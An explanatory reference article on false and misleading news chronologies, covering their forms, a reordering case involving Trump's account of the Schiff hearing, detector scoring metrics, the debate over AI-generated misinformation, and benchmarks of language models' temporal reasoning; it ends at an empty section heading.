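# False timelines and misleading news chronologies written with language models

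## What a false timeline is

A false timeline, or false chronology, is an account that misleads readers about when things happened or in what order. Every event in it may be real. People produced such accounts long before computers could write, but the subject is newly relevant because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write fluent news prose on request and are getting better at working out dates and sequences. Some researchers who test this skill with dates and sequences warn that it could also help people write convincing false timelines.

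### Events, timelines and order

"Event" has a broad meaning in this field. *NarrativeTime* (Rogers, Smelkov and Rumshisky, 2019), a scheme for marking up the order of events in a text, takes its definition from an older standard, TimeML, in which an event is anything that happens, such as a minister's resignation, or any state that holds for a while, such as a drought.

*TimelineReasoner* (Zhang, Li and Dou, 2026) describes making a timeline from news reports as building a coherent, chronological account of how events developed. The result is usually a simpler list of dates, each with a short summary of what happened, which is how *NTS-CoT* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) defines a news timeline. For example, the entry for 7 January 1999 could be the opening of President Bill Clinton's impeachment trial.

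Temporal reasoning means working out when events happened, in what order, how long they lasted and how far apart they were. Readers do it without noticing. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a story that describes an interview and mentions only near its end that the application had made the shortlist in July. The reader then has to place the shortlisting before the interview.

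Sakhawat and colleagues use Allen's 1983 list of 13 ways two stretches of time can be related, of which before and after are only two. One stretch can come before another, run right up to its start, overlap it, start with it, finish with it or fall inside it. Each of these six relations has an inverse, and in the thirteenth the two stretches coincide. A false chronology can get any of them wrong. It can mislead without reversing the order of events, for example by putting a minister in office during a scandal that ended a week before the appointment.

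Writers often tell events out of order. Sakhawat and colleagues wrote and annotated 360 short narratives, and in 23.9% of the pairs where one event clearly came before the other, the text mentioned the later event first. The entry *Time* in the Living Handbook of Narratology distinguishes the order of events in a story from the order in which they are told, and uses Gérard Genette's terms "analepsis" for a flashback and "prolepsis" for a flash-forward. A flashback is truthful as long as the reader can still work out the real order.

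Whether a text's chronology is true depends on the asserted order, the one a reader takes away after allowing for dates and for words like "earlier" and "by then", not on the order in which the text mentions events. In "The minister resigned on Friday. Two days earlier a newspaper had published the letters", the resignation comes first in the text but second in the asserted order. Changing "earlier" to "later" and fixing the tense would make the text assert that the minister resigned before the letters came out.

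A checker reconstructs the evidence-based order from dated sources and compares it with the asserted order. *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines temporally disordered news as an article whose events are all real but whose asserted order conflicts with the evidence. Sometimes the evidence doesn't determine the order of two events. Rogers and colleagues give the example of a man who comes back to New York and later goes to see the film of a book he has already read. The story doesn't show whether he read the book before or after his return. A writer who picked one answer would be going beyond the evidence, which is a lesser fault than contradicting it.

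### Deception and honest error

A chronology is false if it doesn't match the record, but it is deceptive only if someone meant it to mislead. Language models get times wrong even when everyone involved wants them right. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this kind of hallucination, or fluent but false output, "temporal disorientation" and assigns it 12% of identified cases. Its example is a model's assertion that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2016. The example fits the label a little oddly, since Murakami had not won the prize at all and the model made up the event as well as the date.

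Lyu and colleagues counted such errors in timeline writing. Volunteers compared model-written summaries with 1,500 news articles and found unfaithful content in 28.6% of the summaries. Of 300 summaries that each covered one date's events, 23.7% left out important information. The paper's main experiments use Llama 3 8B, a small model by present standards, so the figures are a better guide to the kinds of error than to their frequency in the leading models of 2026.

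Models can also reorder events by accident. In *ChronoFact*, Barik, Hsu and Lee (2024) had a GPT model polish the wording of artificial test claims. In one claim, Nasrallah Peter Sfeir worked as a Catholic priest and then studied at Saint Joseph University. The model reversed the order. The researchers had not asked for this change and had to add a check to catch others like it.

A propagandist could have asked a model for the same sentence, so intent cannot be determined from the text alone. That requires other evidence, such as the instructions someone gave the model or the behaviour of the accounts that spread the result.

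### Six forms

In an invented case, an engineer reports a crack in a dam on 2 May. The town council approves money for repairs on 9 May, but the dam bursts on 16 May. In June a commission opens an inquiry that will report in December. Each row below shows a different way to falsify this record.

| Form | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Invented event among real ones | "On 5 May the engineer withdrew the report." | Evidence that no withdrawal took place |
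| Real events reordered | "The council voted the money only after the dam burst." | The dates of both events, side by side |
| Real event misdated | "The engineer reported the crack in May of the previous year." | The date of that one event |
| Backdated document | A blog post from 20 May carries the date 12 May and "predicts" the burst. | Independent evidence of when the post went online |
| Misleading starting point or omission | An account goes from the engineer's report straight to the burst, with no mention of the vote. | A fuller timeline for comparison |
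| Projection shown as fact | "The inquiry found the council negligent," in an article from July. | The date of the article and the state of the inquiry on that date |

Misdating and reordering are different errors, though they often occur together. Moving the engineer's report back by a year keeps the events in order but lengthens the gap between them, so the council seems to have done nothing about a warning for twelve months. In a case from Barik and colleagues, the wrong date does change the order. The wording of a claim about the war in Ukraine placed a series of ceasefire talks in March 2023, but the evidence placed them in February 2022, before the bombardments described in the same claim. Each event in the claim had some supporting evidence if the dates were not compared.

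Omission is the hardest form to define, because every timeline leaves things out. Lyu and colleagues' system, for example, scores each date by how often the news articles refer to it and how many reports cluster around it, then keeps only the highest-scoring dates. An omission misleads when the missing event would have changed the reader's conclusion, as the council's vote would have. Identifying such an omission requires a judgement about relevance, since a timeline can mislead in this way even if every sentence in it is true.

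Projections raise a different difficulty because they may come true. Rogers and colleagues reserve their main timeline for actual events and put hypotheticals and future events under a separate marker. A writer who presents a forecast as news in effect removes that marker. The July article was false when it was written, even if the inquiry finds the council negligent in December.

### The Schiff memorandum

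A real case of reordering involves President Donald Trump's telephone call with Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, on 25 July 2019. A whistleblower filed a complaint, largely about the call, on 12 August. Newspapers reported the story in mid-September, and on 24 September the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, announced an impeachment inquiry. Within days, the White House released a memorandum of the call, which staff had compiled from notes, and Adam Schiff, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, opened a hearing with a dramatised version of the conversation in which Trump asked Zelensky to "make up dirt" on an opponent. The memorandum contains no request to make anything up.

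Trump later told audiences that Schiff had spoken before the transcript came out. "He did it and then I released the transcript," he said on 12 October at the Values Voter Summit, a conservative conference. In Trump's account, Schiff invented a conversation because he never expected the real one to become public, and the transcript's release exposed him.

According to FactCheck.org's *Trump Muddies Impeachment Timeline*, published that November, the memorandum came out on 25 September and Schiff spoke on 26 September. Fogel (2019) posted the document on the legal affairs site Lawfare at 10:09 on the morning of the 25th, in *White House Releases Memorandum of Ukraine Call*. The House Intelligence Committee hearing recorded in *Whistleblower Disclosure* (2019) began at 9:11 the next morning, so the public had had the memorandum for at least 23 hours. Schiff told the hearing that the record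 had arrived "yesterday", and then gave his version. He and other committee chairs had publicly condemned its contents on the day it appeared, in *Joint Statement from Committee Chairs on Release of Ukraine Call Record* (Schiff, Nadler and colleagues, 2019).

Suppose a fact-checker, human or automatic, splits Trump's claim into its events and looks each one up. The hearing transcript confirms Schiff's retelling, and the White House announcement confirms the release. A checker who stops there will pass the claim as true. The error is in the word "then", which asserts an order that looking up each event separately doesn't test. To find it, the checker has to compare the dates of the two events with the order Trump asserted.

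A checker also has to use the right dates. The White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (2019) carries two dates, 25 July for the call and 24 September for its declassification, but it was released on neither. Confusing these with the release date would do no harm here, because all three fall before Schiff's hearing. But if Schiff had spoken a few days before the release, a checker who used the date of the call would have wrongly rejected the claim that he spoke before the memorandum came out.

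The accusation depends on the order of events. The memorandum was already public when Schiff spoke, so its release could not have exposed what he said. People can still object separately to his performance, which FactCheck.org describes as embellished.

The same remarks contain an invented event. Trump said that the whistleblower "disappeared" once the memorandum came out, while the whistleblower's lawyers were offering Congress written answers under oath. He said that a second whistleblower had disappeared too, but that person came forward only in the first week of October, more than a week after the memorandum's release.

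CNN (2019) had corrected the order of events by 16 October. Trump repeated his version at a rally on 4 November, and PolitiFact was still rating a form of it false in December, in *10 things Donald Trump got wrong about impeachment*. Repeating a claim after it has been corrected is some evidence of intent, but people also go on believing their own mistaken memories, and the dates alone aren't enough to tell which happened here. Trump made the claim himself in speeches and interviews, and AI played no part.

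### Scoring a detector

Researchers who build programs to detect false chronologies report their performance with a few standard measures, some of which make a useless program look good. If 68 of 100 articles are true and 32 have a false chronology, a program that calls every article true has an accuracy (the share of answers that are correct) of 68%, even though it detects none of the false chronologies.

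The base rate is the share of each class in the test set, and it determines the score from always giving the more common answer. The 68 here is realistic because it matches the share of true articles in ChronoFake, the test collection of Wang and colleagues. In the narratives of Sakhawat and colleagues, "before" is the right relation for 60.7% of the scored pairs, so a program can reach that accuracy by always answering "before", without reading the text.

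F1 is harder to fool. It combines precision, the share of flagged articles that really are false, with recall, the share of false articles that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Say a second detector flags 30 of the 100 articles, and 24 of those articles are false. Its precision is 24/30, or 0.80, and its recall is 24/32, or 0.75, which gives an F1 of about 0.77. Its accuracy is 86%. The detector that flags nothing has a recall of zero and, by convention, an F1 of zero.

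Published F1 scores are often averages over the classes. Macro-F1 is the plain mean of the scores for each class, while weighted F1 gives more weight to the more common class. The detector that calls every article true catches no false ones, yet it has a macro-F1 of 0.40 and a weighted F1 of 0.55, because it scores 0.81 on the true articles and 0 on the false ones. Barik and colleagues report macro-F1 and Wang and colleagues report weighted F1, so their figures are not directly comparable.

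A detector that scores well on a test set can also do worse in use, because false chronologies may be much rarer in ordinary news than the 32 in 100 assumed here. The second detector wrongly flagged 6 of the 68 true articles. At the same rates, if it checked 1,000 articles of which only 20 were false, it would catch 15 of them and wrongly flag about 86 true ones, so roughly 85% of its warnings would be mistaken.

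## How a false timeline differs from other false text, and why better models might help

### Two warnings

Two technical papers warn in their appendices that better temporal reasoning could help people write false timelines. In one of them, *Test of Time*, Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) built a set of questions to measure how well language models reason about time. In Appendix G, on possible harms to society, they write that people could exploit progress in this skill to produce misleading content, "such as fake news articles with fabricated timelines". The same paragraph also raises concerns about unequal access to the models and the exposure of private details from people's pasts.

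Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Time-R1*, trained a small model to date past events and predict when future ones would happen, then had it write news items for future months. In their ethical statement, they acknowledge that people could misuse such a model for "generating misleading future-oriented content", and they recommend telling readers when a model has written something, especially about a possible future. They instructed the model to write each item as if on the target date, "not as a prediction from the present". They needed this wording to compare the output with real headlines, but without a label, the same text would present a forecast as fact.

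Neither paper tests its warning. Many of the questions in *Test of Time* are about relations between anonymous entities with labels such as E69, and the rest are calculations with dates and times. The test doesn't involve models writing articles or readers judging them. Liu and colleagues did collect invented news items, but they measured how closely these resembled real news, not whether they misled anyone. The two passages show little more than that the researchers had thought of the risk.

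*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) makes a broader version of the claim, that techniques for refining AI reasoning can also produce more convincing falsehoods. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. *Beyond Belief* (2026) provides some evidence against this. Researchers asked models for a confident false narrative, either directly or after an analysis of the context and the narrative angle, and the two methods gave similar credibility scores. But analyzing a narrative angle is different from checking dates, so the result leaves the narrower claim about timelines open.

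### The argument from consistency

Neither appendix explains how better temporal reasoning would help a deceiver, but the argument is easy to reconstruct. A long false story contains many statements about time, and if they contradict one another, an attentive reader can tell that something is wrong without looking anything up. A model that reasons better about time makes fewer of these mistakes, so readers have less reason to suspect its false stories.

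In the previous section's example of the invented dam, a forger who wants the council to look negligent might move the engineer's report to a year earlier. The council could then no longer have approved the repairs "a week after the report", and the dam could no longer have burst "within a fortnight of the warning". If the mayor took office in January, a different mayor would have received the report. The forger has to find and change every such detail, because any left unchanged could reveal the forgery.

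The number of relations between events grows faster than the number of events. Eight events form 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 pairs, and a story states or implies how the two events in each pair are related. Suppose a model gets each relation wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the story has no errors is (1 − p)^28, which is about 24% if p is 5%, 75% if p is 1% and 97% if p is 0.1%. On these assumptions, a small improvement in accuracy on single relations makes a story much less likely to contradict itself.

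The assumption of independence doesn't hold, because one wrong date among eight events can put up to seven of the 28 pairs in the wrong order. A text that gives each event one date and no other temporal detail also can't contradict itself about time, however wrong the dates are, because the dates settle the order of every pair. A contradiction requires redundant detail, such as a date together with a duration or a phrase like "by then", and a cautious forger can leave most of that out.

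Errors cluster in practice too. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave language models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used an automated checker to find contradictions. Mistakes about factual details tended to occur in the same stories as mistakes about characters and, more weakly, about the timeline. The risk also varies within a story, since contradictions about stated times came, on average, 30% of the story's length after the fact they contradicted. Clustering makes error-free stories more common than the formula predicts. If p is 5%, the average story has 1.4 wrong relations. If these always came in batches of seven, only one story in five would have any, so 80% would be error-free instead of 24%.

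Some better models did make fewer slips in this test. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, made 0.44 errors of timeline and plot logic per 10,000 words, while GPT-5 with reasoning made 0.024, about 18 times fewer. These errors include plot holes, such as effects without causes, as well as wrong dates. Even at GPT-4o's rate, however, only about one in 23 news articles of 1,000 words would contain an error. The true rate could be a few times higher, because the checker misses many errors and news may contain more dates than fiction. Even so, a better model would have few errors to eliminate in a single article. The improvement matters more for a long dossier or a series of linked articles.

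A slip is also less likely to expose a false timeline than it seems, because readers can miss it. Li and colleagues had a model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted contradictions of all kinds, and paid two professional web novelists to find them. The novelists found 171, while the automated checker found 550. Someone skimming the news might well do worse than the novelists, though a fact-checker who was already suspicious would probably do better, since the novelists were paid a dollar a story and got through all 200 in two days.

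The table below applies these detection rates to the eight-event story, still treating every error as independent.

| Chance that each relation is wrong | Story has no slips | Reader who catches 17% of slips notices none | Checker that catches 55% of slips notices none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 79% | 46% |
| 1% | 75% | 95% | 86% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 99.5% | 98% |

Most of the stories in the first row contradict themselves, but nearly four in five would still get past a reader as inattentive as the novelists. Better temporal reasoning would therefore help false stories get past software more than it would help them get past people.

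### What ordinary false text lacks

Language models can write ordinary false text without reasoning about time. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026), a review of the medical literature, describes a study in which Menz and colleagues used a public model to produce 102 disinformation articles about vaccines and e-cigarettes in 65 minutes. The task required a model that could write fluently and would comply with the request. A claim such as "vaccines cause autism" is false on its own, and a checker can test it against medical evidence without putting any events in order.

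A chronology can be false even when each statement in it is true, because it can misrepresent how the statements relate, as in Trump's account of the Schiff hearing. A story has many more relations than statements. Adding a ninth event to a story of eight adds one statement and eight relations, one to each existing event. Software that looks for invented events or suspicious wording will find little in such an article, and Wang and colleagues argue that detectors that rely on an article's content may therefore miss it.

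Checking a timeline also takes more work, because the checker needs dated sources for several events and each source has to concern the right event. Wang and colleagues point out that when the same people do similar things repeatedly, a search can return a plausible report from the wrong period. A checker who looks up one round of ceasefire talks may find a genuine report of another round and mistake it for support for the article.

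The third difference is that a reader may infer a cause that the text never states. For example, a false timeline might say, "The minister dined with the company's chairman on Monday. On Thursday the company won the contract." A reader may suspect corruption, though neither sentence mentions it. If the dinner really took place the following Monday, the false date makes a celebration look like a bribe. Causes come before their effects, so changing the order of events changes which explanations are possible. The writer can deny having accused anyone, and a correction has to address the unstated conclusion as well as the date. Experiments are needed to measure how readily readers draw such conclusions.

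### Who gains from better temporal reasoning

A deceiver may not need a capable model. They can plan a false timeline in a spreadsheet, with a date for every event, and ask a weak model to turn it into prose. This would avoid a weakness that Fatemi and colleagues found in 2024, when a leading model was far better at dating single facts than at ordering whole timelines. Wang and colleagues used a similar method to build ChronoFake, attaching dates to events from Wikipedia before generating the 30,706 articles.

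A false story written from a sorted list of events can still contain inconsistencies, because prose adds details that must fit the dates but aren't in the list, such as people's ages, the season or who held office at the time. A better model can keep track of these details. It can also do the planning for someone who wants a thousand different stories and doesn't want to draw up a thousand lists. This mostly saves the deceiver labour, since a patient person could already have written any one of the stories.

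Reordering a few true events takes even less skill. Trump needed only the word "then" to do it, and the GPT model that Barik and colleagues used accidentally reversed two stages of a man's career. Better temporal reasoning should make such accidents rarer, so better models might reduce the number of false chronologies in short texts, at least if accidental errors outnumber deliberate ones. The published warnings apply more to long accounts, especially ones with many invented events and plenty of temporal detail. A human forger has to work hard to keep such accounts consistent, and training can directly improve a model's consistency. Liu and colleagues, for instance, cut their model's reward whenever the order it gave contradicted its own dates.

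The same skill helps checkers. Wang and colleagues use a language model to work out the order in which an article places events. If the events are real, a checker can compare that order with the recorded dates. A false order will conflict with those dates even if the deceiver has removed every contradiction within the article.

Invented events weaken that advantage, because the lack of a record does little to prove that a private meeting never happened. The deceiver can also run checking software on a draft and revise until it passes, while a newsroom or platform has to apply the same software to a stream of mostly true articles and put up with the false alarms. If models improve equally for both sides, the checker probably benefits more where good dated sources exist, and the deceiver where they don't.

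### Does the supply of false text matter?

The argument so far assumes that more false text, or more consistent false text, would do more harm. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, dispute this for generative AI in general. They argue that demand, more than supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories are already free and plentiful online, yet the average internet user sees very few. Most of the consumption comes from a small, very active group whose members stand out for low trust in institutions or strong partisanship. Because AI doesn't increase demand or attention, they expect most of the extra text to go unread.

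Simon and colleagues are just as doubtful that better quality will make much difference. Producers of misinformation could already have made their work look more professional, and often didn't bother. AI can also improve reliable news. Misleading content is much rarer than reliable content, so they calculate, from earlier work by two of them, that its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much for AI to benefit misinformation more overall.

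They observe that the details of a false story matter less to its audience than the broad narrative it supports. If so, people who already believe that the council was negligent won't check whether the durations add up, and the forger gains little from a model that gets them right. They also observe that fact-checkers struggle more with real pictures taken out of context than with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. Taking a real picture out of context is much like putting true events in a false order, and it needs no advanced technology.

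Simon and Altay (2025) argued in *Don't Panic Yet* that the 2024 elections had supported their earlier view. The large effects many people predicted from AI did not appear, and politicians' own willingness to mislead mattered far more. Simon and Altay also cite research on how hard mass persuasion is. One analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, zero effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another study, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. These are good reasons to doubt that a flood of text would swing a national election. They apply less to a false timeline aimed at one official or one company, where the harm could come from convincing an employer or a few hundred neighbours.

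Most of this evidence comes from wealthy democracies, as Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) extends the demand-side argument to Sudan, where AI deepfakes were few compared with traditional disinformation, and describes people's consumption habits as the bigger problem. But the study is about deepfakes, and false text is easier to make and harder to recognise as AI-generated.

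*Generative propaganda* (2025) found that a propaganda site with ties to Russia published more articles, on a wider range of subjects, after it adopted AI tools. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The increase in output confirms that AI makes false text easier to produce, which Simon and colleagues never really contested, but it doesn't show whether more people read the site. Simon and colleagues also doubted that AI could make messages more persuasive by tailoring them to individuals. Early experiments supported that doubt, but *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI* (2026) reports stronger evidence of persuasion in more recent studies.

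A large volume of false text could also matter even if no single text persuades anyone. *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, the Max Planck Society's summary of the article by Schroeder and colleagues, describes the main danger as synthetic consensus, the illusion that many people agree. A hundred accounts that tell the same false story in different words would have to keep its dates consistent across their posts. Better temporal reasoning might help with that, but so would a shared list of dates.

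Psychologists have argued over whether misinformation causes social problems or only reflects them. Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues called this a false dichotomy in *Thinking clearly about misinformation* (2024). Ecker, Tay and colleagues disputed the claims that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it has no causal influence on political or behavioural outcomes in *Why misinformation must not be ignored* (2025). Altay and Mercier replied in *Misinformation is a symptom* (2026) that people's willingness to believe and act on falsehoods is a sign of deeper problems such as polarisation and mistrust. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues answered in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause* (2026) that the influence runs in both directions, and that a fair estimate of misinformation's effects has to include indirect ones.

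The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Altay and Mercier accept that misinformation shapes the specific form of false beliefs, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism, but deny that it therefore causes behaviour such as refusing a vaccine. On their view, a false timeline of the dam disaster might appeal mainly to people who already distrusted the council. It could still give them the false belief that the council failed to act on a warning for a year. The remaining disagreement is over whether such a belief changes what they do.

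## Tests of how well models order and date events

People who warn about false timelines assume that language models are getting better at temporal reasoning. Researchers measure this ability with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. The best scores have risen a lot since 2024, but they vary widely depending on the kind of events a model has to order and whether it is given the dates.

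### Invented facts about anonymous entities

If a benchmark asks about real events, a model may answer from memory without reasoning. Fatemi and colleagues illustrate this with a list of Chelsea Football Club's head coaches and their dates. When they asked who came before Mauricio Pochettino, Google's Gemini Advanced correctly named Frank Lampard, who had returned for a short second spell. After they replaced the names with labels such as E5 and E2, the model missed the second spell and picked the next coach on the list.

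This is why *Test of Time* uses anonymous entities. A program generates a random network of them, in which each link is an invented relationship with a start and end year. The model reads these facts as text and answers questions such as which entity held a role in 1932, or which held it first. There are 2,800 of these questions, ten for each combination of seven kinds of network, eight kinds of question and five ways of arranging the facts. Another 1,850 questions test arithmetic with dates and times.

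GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, answered 92.00% of the questions correctly on networks taken from the public database Wikidata with the names removed. It answered 40.25% correctly on complete networks, where every entity is linked to every other. The complete networks averaged about 620 facts, compared with 25 for the Wikidata networks, so the gap reflects the amount of text as well as the difficulty of the reasoning. A news story is closer in size to the Wikidata networks.

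Accuracy also depended on the kind of question. GPT-4 was right 89% of the time about when a relationship started or ended, but only 28% of the time when it had to list entities in chronological order. The best model on that task, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached 36%. On the arithmetic questions, GPT-4 scored 88% for time zones and 16% for durations, although about a fifth of its wrong durations were within a day of the right answer.

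The researchers avoided some of these errors simply by grouping the facts by entity and sorting them by start date instead of shuffling them. This raised Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on the network questions from 46% to 74%. People can organize facts the same way to get a reliable timeline from a model, whether they want to deceive readers or check a chronology.

### Events the model already knows

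Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, tested models on real events. They were interested in finance, where researchers test a model's forecasts on past data and may tell it to use only information from before, say, 2016. The model can follow that instruction only if it can tell what came before 2016.

To test ordering separately from knowledge of dates, the researchers first asked the model for the year of each event, one at a time, and dropped any event it misdated. They then set three tasks: sorting a shuffled list, picking out the items that met a condition and sorting those, and spotting anachronisms. The table gives the share of shuffled lists that were sorted without error.

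| Items in list | GPT-4.1, 20th-century events | GPT-4.1, US presidents | GPT-5 at low effort, presidents | GPT-5 at medium or high effort, presidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 0% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | – | 9% | 95% | 100% |

GPT-4.1 ordered the 20-event lists better than its score of zero suggests. It averaged 0.87 on Kendall's tau, which is the share of event pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. That means it ordered about 178 of the 190 pairs in each list correctly, on average. But even one wrong pair can mislead, as in Trump's account of the Schiff hearing.

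Most of the errors disappeared when models reasoned at length before answering. GPT-5 has a setting for reasoning effort, and at medium and high effort it ordered every list perfectly, up to the full set of 43 presidents. (The researchers left out Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump, whose terms weren't consecutive.) Claude 3.7 Sonnet did equally well with its "extended thinking" mode switched on. The paper's abstract reports that GPT-5's performance declined at low effort, but the detailed results show only the small drop at 25 names. Its performance fell sharply at the minimal setting, where it did about as badly as GPT-4.1.

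These perfect scores are for ordering presidents, whose sequence appears in many books and web pages. In one reasoning trace, Claude wrote out the terms of office and then marked the names that weren't on the list it had to sort. This method is sensible, but it relies on having memorised the whole sequence, and no such list exists for last month's events in a town council.

The second task required models to select the presidents born in Ohio or Virginia before sorting them. In 100 attempts, GPT-4.1 never selected exactly the right 15. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so twice without extended thinking and 98 times with it, and GPT-5 at medium effort did so every time.

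Anachronisms were easier for GPT-4.1, which was right more than 90% of the time about whether a president could, for example, have flown in an aeroplane while in office. However, it wrongly accepted that Barack Obama could have used generative AI as president. In mixed batches of six questions, its accuracy fell from 95% on whether two presidents were ever alive at the same time to 85% on whether four were.

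### News and conversations

*TIME*, a 2025 benchmark by Wei, Li and colleagues, has 38,522 questions based on Wikidata, news articles and long conversations. For the news questions, the model receives the three articles that a search program ranks as most relevant. One task is to put three events in chronological order, and no model got more than 30% of these questions right. Random guessing would get about 17% right, since three events have six possible orders.

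The leading models were tested on only a small, hand-checked part of the benchmark. Among them, OpenAI's o3-mini did best on this task, answering 8 of 29 questions correctly (27.6%). Wei and colleagues note that GPT-4o scored ten percentage points lower with one search method than with two others, but that difference is only three questions and could easily be chance.

In the conversations, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were right 87% of the time about which of two events came first, but put only 10% of full timelines in the correct order. Speakers also use phrases like "last Saturday", which a model can date only by finding out when the conversation took place.

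One mid-sized model trained to reason scored 24 points higher than its ordinary counterpart at comparing the order of two events in conversations, but 12 points lower at finding when an event happened. Wei and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model that first retrieves the wrong fact can get stuck in a cycle of overthinking instead of correcting the error.

### Results from 2026

More recent models still have trouble with unfamiliar sequences. For *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) collected 644 Bangladeshi customs documents issued between 1969 and 2025, many of which amend earlier ones. In one task, they removed the dates from a set of legal changes, usually three or four, and asked models to put them in order. The table shows how often four of the nine models got the whole order right.

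| Model | From memory | With search | With the right documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 26% | 31% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 26% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 27% | 31% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 30% | 67% |

The models may have scored low from memory because they never saw these documents in training, though outsiders can't check whether they did. Search helped only a little, because the search program matched passages by meaning, not date, and often missed a step in a rule's history. Even when given all the relevant documents, the best models got a third of the sequences wrong.

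The researchers also tried to mislead the models with a confident statement that named the wrong version of a rule. When this statement came after search results that included the correct version, no model got more than about 25% of the answers fully right. A chatbot asked to write an article from a false timeline could therefore repeat the timeline's errors, even if the prompt also includes the correct dates.

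A third task was to spot statements in which the researchers had changed a value, a document or a date. GPT-5.2 flagged 92% of them from memory. But its accuracy across altered and unaltered statements was only 59%, which implies that it also flagged about three quarters of the true ones. It did better with search, although the published figures still imply that it wrongly flagged about 30% of the true statements.

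In *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles*, Wang and Dong (2026) tried to separate looking up dates from reasoning about them. Each of their 600 puzzles gives clues to a date, such as a historical event, the president in office or the day of the week, and asks for every date that fits. GPT-5 solved 55.3% of the puzzles without tools, and 84.7% when the researchers replaced clues such as the historical event with explicit dates. Web search helped, but models nearly always did better with the explicit dates. The researchers estimated human accuracy at 80%, based on one of them trying 30 puzzles with a web browser.

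How people use a model can matter more than which model they choose. In *AI Historian*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) dated events in the *Shiji*, a Chinese history that spreads its account of a single war across different people's biographies. They scored each answer by how much it overlapped with the range of months that experts had assigned to the sentence. A model given the text and asked directly for dates scored 17.1%, while human annotators scored 81.3%.

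Lu and colleagues then divided the work among several AI agents. Some identified the people in each sentence, extracted expressions of time and marked flashbacks. Others grouped sentences that shared a date and checked whether passages in two biographies described the same event before using one to date the other. This system scored 86.2% in 14 minutes, while the human annotators took an hour and a half. The researchers repeated the test with five models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the step-by-step method beat direct prompting by a wide margin with each one. Opus 5 did best, with an average of 90.7%. There were only six test cases, all about three men from the same period, so the system might do worse on other material. Still, scores in other benchmarks may be low partly because researchers asked for the whole answer at once.

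A test by Sakhawat and colleagues, from October 2026, is a harder test of reading because most of its narratives contain no dates. The researchers asked five smaller or cheaper models to fill in a large grid with the relation between every pair of events. The models often wrote rows of the wrong length, which the scoring program discarded. In the remaining rows, the best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, classified about 75% of pairs correctly, compared with 59% for always answering "before". All the models did worst on flashbacks, and they almost never recognised events that partly overlapped.

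Sakhawat and colleagues also tested whether the models' answers contradicted one another, and found that consistency had little to do with accuracy. When they used a program to change as few answers as possible until the whole timeline was consistent, accuracy on the pairs the models had answered hardly changed.

None of these tests includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so their scores probably understate what is now possible.

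### Events after the training data ends

A model's training text ends at a certain date, its knowledge cutoff, so the model has no information about later events unless someone supplies it or the model searches for it. On 3 January 2026, United States forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later, a journalist at *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. Claude and Google's chatbot correctly confirmed the capture, but ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," and attributed the confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation. The search service Perplexity also denied the capture and wrote that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025".

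*Wired* used a version of ChatGPT with a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. Gary Marcus argued in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that language models on their own are inevitably stuck in the past. He got correct answers a couple of hours later and concluded that OpenAI had apparently patched this particular problem.

CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) instead attributes the original error to the system that decides when to search. When its researchers, at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. Searching takes time and money, and chatbots don't do it for every question. Perplexity's spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which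 can lead it to use less computing power on the answer.

The two explanations are compatible. ChatGPT had no record of the capture because of its cutoff, and it didn't find one because it didn't search. But the cutoff alone can't explain why the answer changed within days. A model that searches is limited by what it looks up rather than by what it learned in training, and it can still miss a lot, as the customs documents show.

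The denials were also false chronologies of a kind, because they presented an old state of affairs as current. This was accidental, but their tone could persuade users that the true reports were misinformation.

### Ordering events and inventing a false order

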